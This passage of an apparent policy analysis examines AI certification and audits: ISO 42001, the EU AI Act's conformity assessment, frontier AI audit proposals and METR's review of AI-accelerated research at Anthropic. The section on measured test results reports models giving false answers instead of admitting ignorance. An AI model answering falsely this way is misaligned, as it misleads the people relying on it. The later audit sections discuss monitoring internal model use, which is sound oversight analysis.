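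A purchasing requirement usually causes a shortage of assessors. In December 2025, there were 92 authorised assessment organisations with 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. If 80,000 firms need an assessment every three years, about 26,700 are needed each year, and each lead assessor would have to complete 92 a year, or nearly two a week. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), experts say the Pentagon needs thousands of third-party assessors, not about 100.

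GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for this shortage. Officials intended to waive the requirement where necessary, which would have weakened the scheme without adding assessors. The suspension may make the next shortage worse because it did nothing to reward firms that had trained assessors in expectation of work. But a rapid increase in the number of assessors could make them more lenient, since contractors choose who assesses them. New York's garages became more lenient as the number of competitors grew.

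Firms that see no benefit in a certificate respond best to a purchasing requirement, because they then need the certificate to win contracts. Otherwise, their own experience gives them little reason to get one. In DSIT's survey, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and only the worst 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. The government's campaign cited an average of £195,000 for a significant incident. Both figures can be correct, because the worst incidents are rare and a survey of this size cannot measure them well. A small firm may never experience one, and if it did, its customers would bear part of the damage.

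A firm that certifies only to win a contract may not take security any more seriously. One small business told DSIT's interviewers that its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure". The basic British certificate makes this easy because no outsider tests the firm's systems. Other firms may want to comply but have equipment that can't meet the standard. A large manufacturer said its machines rely on old software that Cyber Essentials would not accept. If certification were required for government contracts, that company could lose them and still keep using the same machines.

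## Voluntary AI certification and the barriers of cost and awareness

Few small British firms hold a cybersecurity certificate, but the largest AI companies quickly had their AI management certified without being legally required to. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI, in December 2023. AWS announced its certificate eleven months later, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance*, and Anthropic (2025) announced one in January 2025. They could move quickly partly because the certificate does not require a company's models to pass a safety test.

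### What an ISO 42001 auditor examines

ISO 42001 covers a company's system for managing AI, as ISO 9001 covers its system for managing quality. The company must assess the risks of its AI, decide who is responsible for them, check whether its measures work and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls specific to AI, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. But Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The company chooses controls that suit the risks it has found and explains why it left out the others.

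The auditor first reviews the company's documents, then uses records and interviews to check whether staff do what the documents describe. Smaller audits follow every year, with a full one when the certificate expires. The Compliance Atlas' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026) lists the AI-specific evidence, including model documentation, system impact assessments and life cycle controls. The audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, also covered data management, human oversight and suppliers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*.

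If a developer's procedures require it to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and require a manager to sign the result, an auditor can ask for the test record and the signature. But if the model gave dangerous help and the manager released it anyway, the developer can still conform to the standard, as long as the decision followed the company's own criteria for acceptable risk. SB 53 has the same weakness because it also largely lets the developer decide how much risk is too much.

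Test results for models from certified companies differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often 26 models gave a false answer when they could have admitted that they didn't know. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports rates from 22% to 94%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 26% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 92%, although Anthropic holds the certificate and Google holds it for its Gemini app. False answers are a minor problem compared with biological weapons, but they are easy to measure, and a customer could not have predicted this difference from the certificates.

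The developer chooses and pays the certifier, as factories in Gujarat once did with their auditors. Anthropic's certifier, Schellman, had been accredited for ISO 42001 for less than four months. ISO published its rules for bodies that certify AI management systems in 2025, after the first companies had their certificates. The rules cover auditors' competence and how long an audit should take. In May 2026, auditors were still working out what evidence to ask for, according to The Compliance Atlas.

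In published results, AWS had no findings in its first yearly follow-up audit, and Microsoft 365 Copilot had no non-conformities in two consecutive audits. These companies may well run their systems carefully, but nobody repeats a random sample of the audits, so outsiders can't tell whether the clean results come from careful companies or lenient auditors.

### Who holds the certificate, and for what

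A company can certify some of its products and leave out others. AWS's certificate covers four services, including one that transcribes speech and one that extracts text from documents. Google's covers its cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft has certified 365 Copilot, a security assistant and the AI models it offers through its Azure cloud, and IBM has certified the management system behind its Granite language models. A customer who sees the certificate on a company's website therefore has to check whether it covers the product they are considering.

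Sources conflict on whether OpenAI holds an ISO 42001 certificate. The think tank CEPA says it does, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists certificates for security and privacy and none for ISO 42001. That page lists certificates by product, so it could omit one that the company holds for something else.

### How far the practices have spread

Many more companies have adopted some safety practices than have certified them. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of about 500 organisations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, which also supplied the figures on business practice in Stanford HAI's report. The share without any policy on responsible AI, a term that includes fairness and privacy as well as safety, had fallen from 24% to 11% in a year. About 36% said ISO 42001 had influenced their practices, though a company can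 borrow ideas from a standard without hiring an auditor.

The organisations averaged 2.3 on a four-point maturity scale, where 2 means that a company is still building the practices into its work and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. Companies that had put AI specialists or internal auditors in charge of responsible AI averaged 2.6, while those with nobody clearly in charge averaged 1.8. Naming an accountable person looks like an inexpensive way to improve, but part of the gap probably exists because careful companies are more likely to name someone in the first place.

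All of these figures are probably too high. The respondents were responsible for AI governance or expert in it, so the survey would tend to miss companies that employ no such person. The respondents were also assessing their own organisations.

Frontier developers have kept some of their public safety promises much better than others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found the most commitment to measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, and the least to securing model weights. This is roughly what the adoption condition predicts, because outsiders can see whether a company labels its images but not whether a thief could copy its weights, and strong security is expensive.

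Governments have sponsored voluntary schemes too. The G7 countries and the OECD set up a reporting framework, named after the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers describe how they manage risks. The OECD analysed 20 participating organisations. According to Bengio and colleagues, most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice.

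OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* illustrates the difficulty. Before launching GPT-4o, the company gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to the model for several months. That is a serious effort, but a reader would also need to know what the testers found, how much of it OpenAI fixed and whether the fixes lasted after the launch.

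Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, offers companies free software for testing their own AI systems but sets no pass mark. In September 2025, the British government published a roadmap for outside checks on AI, which it calls third-party AI assurance. The roadmap starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do the checks, and leaves certifying those people for later.

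### What holds companies back

McKinsey also asked what stood in the way of responsible AI measures, and 59% of respondents cited gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51% a year earlier. Limited resources or budgets followed at 48%, regulatory uncertainty at 41% and technical limitations at 38%. Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives.

The respondents were organisations in many industries, none of them in China, and most presumably use AI rather than develop it. The question was about safety measures in general, so the 48% is not the share who find certification too expensive. Respondents can also only report a knowledge gap they are aware of, so the survey hardly captures companies that have never heard of the practices, just as most British businesses have never heard of Cyber Essentials.

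Even organisations that recognise a risk may not act on it. In the same survey, 44% of organisations considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% were addressing it.

In *From Obligation to Specification*, a much smaller study of companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners and interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany. Fourteen of the 15 practitioners thought the Act important for their organisation or projects, but only one worked somewhere that had fully implemented its internal requirements. Respondents said they lacked time for the Act alongside their daily work and were unsure how to apply its provisions to a real project. Nine named the cost and effort of preparing data for checks as an obstacle, but the survey did not cover the price of a certificate.

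These numbers come from 15 volunteers, so they can't be generalised. Two-thirds of the respondents worked for organisations with at least 250 employees. If large organisations that take an interest in the law find it hard to interpret, small ones probably find it harder. In interviews with 23 organisations, which Lai and colleagues also cite, tight deadlines, high costs and unequal access to the committees that write standards were a particular problem for start-ups and other small firms.

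Developers who build on open models, whose weights anyone can download, must also find and combine their own safety filters, while a company that rents access to a closed model usually gets some with it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that the available tools often duplicate each other or don't work together, which adds to development time and cost. The paper came out of a meeting partly funded by Mozilla, which promotes open software, and it favours better open tools. But the complaint is plausible, since more than ten organisations were publishing overlapping work on AI security and safety in 2024.

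### The same certificate for a small and a frontier developer

Thousands of small AI developers may lack the money, staff or knowledge to get certified. The handful of frontier developers employ AI safety specialists and have published their own safety frameworks, so they almost certainly know about the practices.

Openlayer, which sells software for testing AI and documenting compliance, estimates that a first ISO 42001 audit costs between $5,000 and $30,000 or more, and that certification takes 6 to 12 months. The range seems to leave out the company's own staff time. The following example uses the $30,000 figure, and all its other numbers are hypothetical. Preparation costs a small developer $60,000, about half a year of one employee's time, and a frontier developer $6 million. Each company loses 1% of its yearly revenue if it delays a new model by a month.

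| | Small developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $1 million | $20 billion |
| Audit and preparation | $90,000 | $6.03 million |
| Audit and preparation as a share of revenue | 9% | 0.03% |
| Loss from a one-month delay | $10,000 | $200 million |

Certification costs the small developer nine times as much as the delay and might use up its profit for the year, while the delay costs the frontier developer about 33 times as much as certification. A subsidy that paid the whole audit fee would cut the small developer's bill by a third and make no difference to the frontier developer. The small developer would still need someone with the time and knowledge to prepare for certification.

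In McKinsey's survey, 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company of that size, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue.

An ISO 42001 audit is annual and doesn't hold up a release, so the large companies had little reason to refuse it. They have more reason to resist practices that delay releases. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues observe in *Building Trust* (2024) that many companies racing for market share put speed ahead of thorough safety testing. A month's delay may cost more than a month's sales, because customers who switch to a rival may not come back.

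Frontier developers also keep a lot secret. On an index of how much AI companies disclose about their models, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. Stanford HAI compared the published results for seven leading models from 2025. Almost all had results on the usual tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming, but only one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of nine tests related to safety and responsible AI. HAI points out that the companies do run safety tests internally, but they rarely publish results that customers could compare, so customers can't reward the more careful ones.

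### Free tools and the example of HTTPS

Website encryption spread quickly once it became free. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. To use it, a site needs a digital certificate showing that its operator controls the web address. Site owners used to buy these certificates and install them by hand, so many small sites had none. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service whose certificates are free and easy to obtain, with helping HTTPS become standard.

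They give no figures, and they say other factors contributed. Browser makers, for example, began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites. In the adoption condition, the cost c fell to almost nothing while the market value m rose, so the spread of HTTPS doesn't show what free certificates would have achieved alone.

An AI certificate would be much harder to offer for free than an HTTPS certificate. Let's Encrypt's software can check in seconds whether someone controls a web address, so each extra certificate costs almost nothing to issue. But an ISO 42001 auditor has to read documents and question staff. If governments made these audits free, they would have to pay the auditors or accept a much less thorough check. Let's Encrypt's certificates also confirm only control of the address, so a fraudster can get one for a fake bank's website.

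Sidhpurwala and colleagues identify a second difference. Encrypting a website's traffic does not make the site worse, but making an AI model safer may make it less capable, and companies may not accept that. Free tools should therefore work best for practices that software can carry out without weakening the product, such as signing software so that users can tell whether anyone has altered it. After attackers tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020, many programmers began signing their software, helped by simple free tools such as Sigstore.

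Free guidance is cheaper to provide than free audits, and small developers evidently want it. Online questionnaires that tell companies what the EU's AI Act requires of them have become popular, and one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools of this kind, including the European Commission's own. The researchers also described six imaginary AI systems to eight of the tools and studied the 48 resulting reports.

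The tools varied widely in quality. They were better at explaining how the Act classifies systems by risk than at covering duties such as cybersecurity and data governance. Many reports didn't establish whether the user was the system's provider or a business using it, although the duties depend on this. The advice often repeated the law without specifying who should do what next. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the tools could create a "false sense of compliance". A developer that might otherwise have hired a lawyer probably won't after receiving a reassuring report. A government that offers such a tool should therefore test it on cases with known answers before promoting it.

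### Buyers and insurers

Customers can make certification worthwhile even when no law requires it. CEPA argues that ISO 42001 gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages its AI. As with government purchasing, developers that want these customers' business learn about the standard and have a reason to certify. But small developers still have to pay the $90,000, so buyers who insist on a certificate may push business towards larger suppliers.

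Buyers mainly ask for protection from harm to themselves. The certificates and audits that OpenAI lists for its business products concern security and privacy, which matter to a customer whose data passes through ChatGPT. Its government versions are approved under FedRAMP, the program US federal agencies use to vet cloud services. Customers have much less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers, such as testing whether a model could help with a biological attack.

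Insurers could in principle reward precautions that customers ignore, because they pay when a developer they cover harms outsiders. An insurer could inspect developers or require a certificate, and charge careful companies less. This should work reasonably well for frequent and limited losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, since past claims would show which precautions save money. For a catastrophe, insurers have no past claims to learn from, and the damage could far exceed what any policy pays. Because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, it has no more reason than the developer to pay to prevent damage beyond that limit.

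## The EU AI Act: which systems need an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some safety precautions compulsory. The provider of a high-risk AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For many high-risk systems, the provider alone judges whether the system meets them.

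### Who assesses what

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or its connection to a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas. These include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, which covers credit scoring, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

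Both groups must meet the same requirements. The provider must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system, keep logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, which includes a plan for monitoring the AI after sale.

Article 43 determines who checks all this.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
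|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider alone, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the product's own law requires |

A provider that needs outside assessment may choose any notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. But for systems meant for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

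A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so a system that keeps learning can change considerably without a new assessment.

### A hiring tool

Employment is on the Annex III list, but the Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Software that only sorts job applications by vacancy might qualify, but software that ranks them would not, since it affects whom the employer invites to interview. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

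The company then follows the internal control procedure in *Annex VI* (2024) of the Act. It checks that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

If the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the provider's own tests may reveal it. If they don't, someone has to notice after the tool is on sale. Rejected applicants are unlikely to, because they seldom see how the software ranked anyone else. An employer with many applicants could compare the rankings, but may have no reason to look. The chance of detection, p, therefore depends heavily on how often national authorities examine such tools without waiting for a complaint.

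### A face-recognition system

The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives software that finds public figures in television archives as an example of high-risk remote identification. The legal text in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes from this category software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, for instance to unlock a phone.

The company may assess its own software only if harmonised standards exist for the Act's requirements and it has applied them in full. Those standards are not yet complete, so it would currently need a notified body. The body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can ask for the training data and further tests, and must run tests itself if the company's are unsatisfactory. After issuing a certificate, it continues to audit the company and can test the system again.

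As more standards appear, fewer biometric systems will need an outside assessor. The reasoning is presumably that a detailed standard leaves the provider less room for judgement. But a standard doesn't give a company a reason to assess itself strictly. Gujarat's factory auditors had a precise limit to check, and many still reported false numbers.

An amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), treats some of the largest AI companies differently. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission becomes responsible for any outside assessment and has a notified body do the work on its behalf. The company still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment if the work is poor. This is closer to the reformed system in Gujarat than anything else in Article 43 is, though it will probably cover few systems.

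### A medical device

A third company makes software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. Suppose medical device law requires a notified body to assess software in its risk class. The software is itself a regulated product, so it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

The manufacturer follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Besides reviewing clinical evidence, the notified body checks, for example, whether the training scans represent the patients the software will be used on. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying again. The manufacturer can add the AI Act's quality procedures to the quality system it already runs for medical devices.

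The same procedure applies if the device also has a use listed in Annex III. For example, a medical device that recognises emotions follows the medical device procedure rather than the biometric one.

However, the AI Act's duties may be limited where product laws already provide at least equivalent protection for the same matters, once the Commission has specified those cases. It must do so by August 2027.

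### When product law decides what is risky

In July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues, four specialists at the German Accreditation Body writing in a personal capacity, criticised this dependence on product law. Their employer accredits certifiers, so it has some stake in outside assessment, but they base their argument on the text of the laws.

Their main objection is that AI in a product counts as high-risk only where product law already requires an outside assessment. Most of these laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters rarely considered that a simple product might acquire a safety component that had learned its behaviour from data. The AI may make the product much more dangerous without changing its classification. The manufacturer then doesn't have to meet any of the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on training data and human oversight.

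Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in classes where ordinary devices do. So custom-made software might not be high-risk under the AI Act even if it guides a decision in which a mistake could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators overlooked this.

They also doubt that procedures designed for physical products suit AI. Under some of these procedures, a notified body examines a specimen once and never audits the manufacturer's quality system. That may be enough for a metal part, but an AI system can deteriorate or become more biased as it learns from its users, so an assessor also needs to know how the company notices and corrects such changes.

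Jacobs and colleagues wrote about the Commission's proposal for an amendment. The final text, adopted the same month, dealt with some of their points.

| Point raised by Jacobs and colleagues | Position after the amendment |
|---|---|
| Product law decides which AI is high-risk | Unchanged |
| Most custom-made medical devices escape | Unchanged |
| Some product procedures include no audit of the quality system | Corrected: the assessment must include an audit and later surveillance |
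| The proposal would have dropped compulsory checks of documents and tests of the AI itself | Avoided: the final text keeps them |
| A literal reading would let a product escape high-risk status if its maker could self-assess by using harmonised standards | Largely settled: the product remains high-risk, though its maker may still self-assess |
| Self-assessed Annex III systems get no outside surveillance of their quality systems | Unchanged |

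The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 reached the same conclusion on the literal reading, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The amendment improved the assessment of high-risk products, but it also reduced the number of products that count as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. A product that needs outside assessment only because of a risk such as radio interference also no longer counts as high-risk.

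This part of the Act no longer covers AI in machinery, which machinery law now governs alone. Jacobs and colleagues had praised that law for requiring outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to it by August 2028. The level of protection is supposed to stay the same, but nobody can judge whether it will until those requirements exist.

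### The case for self-assessment

The Act says it limits outside assessment because suitable assessors are scarce. The European Commission's *Recital 125* cites the experience of existing product certifiers and the different kind of risk involved, and describes the limit as appropriate at least at first. An engineer who can tell whether a lift is safe may not know how to test a hiring tool for discrimination. An unqualified assessor would add a fee and a delay but detect little, and the certificate might make employers less careful.

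Self-assessment is also faster, because a provider doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor to be available. This matters for software that changes often, since each substantial modification needs a new assessment. The shortage of medical device certifiers gives reason to worry that a general requirement to use notified bodies would keep good systems off the market.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could become circular, because certifiers have little reason to employ specialists in hiring tools or credit scoring while no provider of these systems needs an outside assessment, and the lack of specialists is then a reason not to require one. The Commission could avoid this by announcing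 an extension several years ahead, starting with one area.

Cost is the other main argument. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission forecast that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. But a supporting study involving the think tank CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain.

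The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the higher figures to argue that it could cost a small company €400,000 and the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the high estimates applied only to companies that were doing none of the required work already. Both sides were forecasting the effect of a draft law, and actual costs will not be known until companies have to comply. However, the preamble to the 2026 amendment acknowledges that the burden has been heavier than expected.

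If the study is roughly right, fines alone may not be enough to make small providers comply. For most violations, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks at most €150,000, less than the lowest estimate of the cost of a new quality system. In the adoption condition, c exceeds F, so compliance would not be worthwhile even if every violation were detected. The rest of the incentive has to come from the threat of losing the right to sell the tool.

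The amendment lets small and medium-sized providers without partner or linked companies simplify parts of their quality system, and it requires notified bodies to accept a shorter form of technical documentation from smaller providers.

### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did their own assessment of software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was originally built for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Nobody maintained the original, so they rebuilt it and then assessed it using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

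The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions and was right 54% of the time, but its predictions were almost as uncertain as they could be. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even spread over four emotions would give 25%. The entropy of its predictions was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The earlier assessment, which relied on documentation, had missed this serious weakness.

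The researchers then added training images, labelled the people in them by apparent age, sex and race, and enlarged the model. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%. They concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

The trial supports self-assessment as a way to improve a product, since the catalogue's questions helped the team find problems that it then fixed. It gives less reason to rely on self-assessment in place of an outside check. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%, below the 60% minimum the team applied to the system overall. The team accepted this because it couldn't find more images of old people, who were not the installation's main audience. An outside assessor might have accepted it too, but would have had no stake in the decision. The new model may also be overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy by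 ten points, but the researchers don't discuss this.

The exercise covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, leaving out security and data protection, among others. It also has no legal force. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the project had no quality management system or monitoring plan of the kind the Act requires. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so a company selling this software under the high-risk rules would need a notified body until harmonised standards are ready. The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

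### Late standards and new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to AI in products from August 2027. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to the fact that standards and guidance were late, and that national authorities and assessment arrangements were slow to be set up.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that,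 in that case, they will not address comments from the consultation until the next version. Companies get the standards sooner, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers already pointed out.

Only one of the standards, on quality management systems, was finished by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, although the Parliament's researchers date it to October. The risk management standard was still a draft in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is due in January 2027. A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

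The face-recognition company's exemption from using a notified body depends on standards for the system itself, including its training data and accuracy, so the quality management standard is not enough. The new dates are fixed. If the system standards are still missing in December 2027, every new biometric system will need a notified body just as the first bodies are starting work.

Certifiers have been able to apply for designation under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission's proposal for the amendment already listed delays in designating them among the main problems. The amendment simplifies applications for certifiers that also work under product laws. It also introduces codes for the kinds of AI each certifier may assess, with separate codes for image processing, generative AI and agents. The codes should stop certifiers from assessing technology they don't understand, but will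 also split a small supply of certifiers into smaller groups.

Bodies that already assess medical devices and other products may assess the AI in them for now, if authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this permission lasts 18 months, which means it would end six months before the rules for products begin. The article gives no end date, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for designation after 18 months may keep assessing. Designation was slow under the medical device rules, so some bodies may well be in that position.

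Systems already on the market can stay exempt indefinitely. A hiring tool sold before December 2027 doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, though one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, even those that would make the tool safer.

### General-purpose models

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude need no certificate under the Act. Article 43 covers AI systems built for particular high-risk uses, while general-purpose models have their own chapter. The Commission supervises the providers of these models directly. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover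 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for these models. Instead it points providers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the duties. Providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can more easily dispute that a provider has done enough.

For models that pose systemic risks, the code calls for testing by qualified independent evaluators as well as by the company's own staff. A company may skip the independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in a field with few experts, but it gives companies little reason to help that field grow. The company looks for the evaluators itself, and their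 work provides evidence to the Commission but does not lead to a certificate that a customer could ask to see.

A hiring tool built on one of these models can therefore reach the market without a notified body examining either the tool or the model. The tool's provider has to rely on information from the model's developer, and the amendment now requires them to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will supply.

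## What an audit of a frontier AI developer involves

The EU's Code of Practice calls for independent tests of the most capable models, but an evaluator can test a model thoroughly and still learn little about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues propose a much broader audit, in which outsiders with access to confidential information would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true. These auditors would also judge the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, combining a compliance audit with an adequacy assessment.

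The proposal has 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Several others work at METR or Apollo Research, which already assess frontier developers, or at UL Solutions, which certifies products. Many of the rest are academics. A listed author doesn't necessarily endorse every claim.

### What the auditor would examine

The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each, the auditor would look at the company's software, computing hardware and decision-making.

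A developer might train a model that it considers too dangerous to sell, but let its own engineers use it to write code. Tests of the products on sale would miss this model. A frontier AI auditor would ask what the model can do on the company's computers, who could copy its weights, who approved its internal use and what they knew at the time. The auditor might also learn from interviews that managers had pressed the safety team to sign off early to meet a launch date.

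The frontier auditor would choose its own tests and criteria, whereas an ISO 42001 auditor mostly checks that the company follows the company's own system.

The proposal applies to developers that keep their weights private and whose models are no more than about a year behind the best. It leaves out businesses that use somebody else's model without significantly extending what it can do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

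Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit's results.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; mainly covers a particular system | Lowest, though equal to the best current practice | Starting point for all frontier AI |
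| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements; covers risks across the company | Higher | Near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Covers the full range of systems, processes and risks; the auditor verifies more claims directly | Higher still | Not yet feasible; research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | As broad as AAL-3, with the fewest assumptions | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; research, with pilots after AAL-3 |

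The amount of computing power a developer used to train a model can determine whether a law like SB 53 applies. An AAL-1 auditor checking the developer's figure might accept the company's summary of the training run, while an AAL-2 auditor might read the logs and question the engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the logs were complete and unaltered. Each level takes more time and money than the one before.

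The two levels feasible today would work best on companies that are honest but careless or overconfident. Volkswagen's engineers lied to regulators for years, and only AAL-4 is meant to rule out that kind of deception.

### Keeping the auditor independent

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships. People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

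Another proposal is an auditor of auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Gujarat's experience suggests that the body should also repeat some audits, because auditors there reported false readings despite holding official certificates.

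### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside assessment in 2026 tested several of these ideas. It examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next one sooner, the company has less time to check that a model is safe before using it to build its successor.

Anthropic's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

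In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks from mid-August to late October examining the speed-up from inside the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

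METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and the amount spent on running AI agents. It interviewed about 15 employees, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up collected and explained data for it. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

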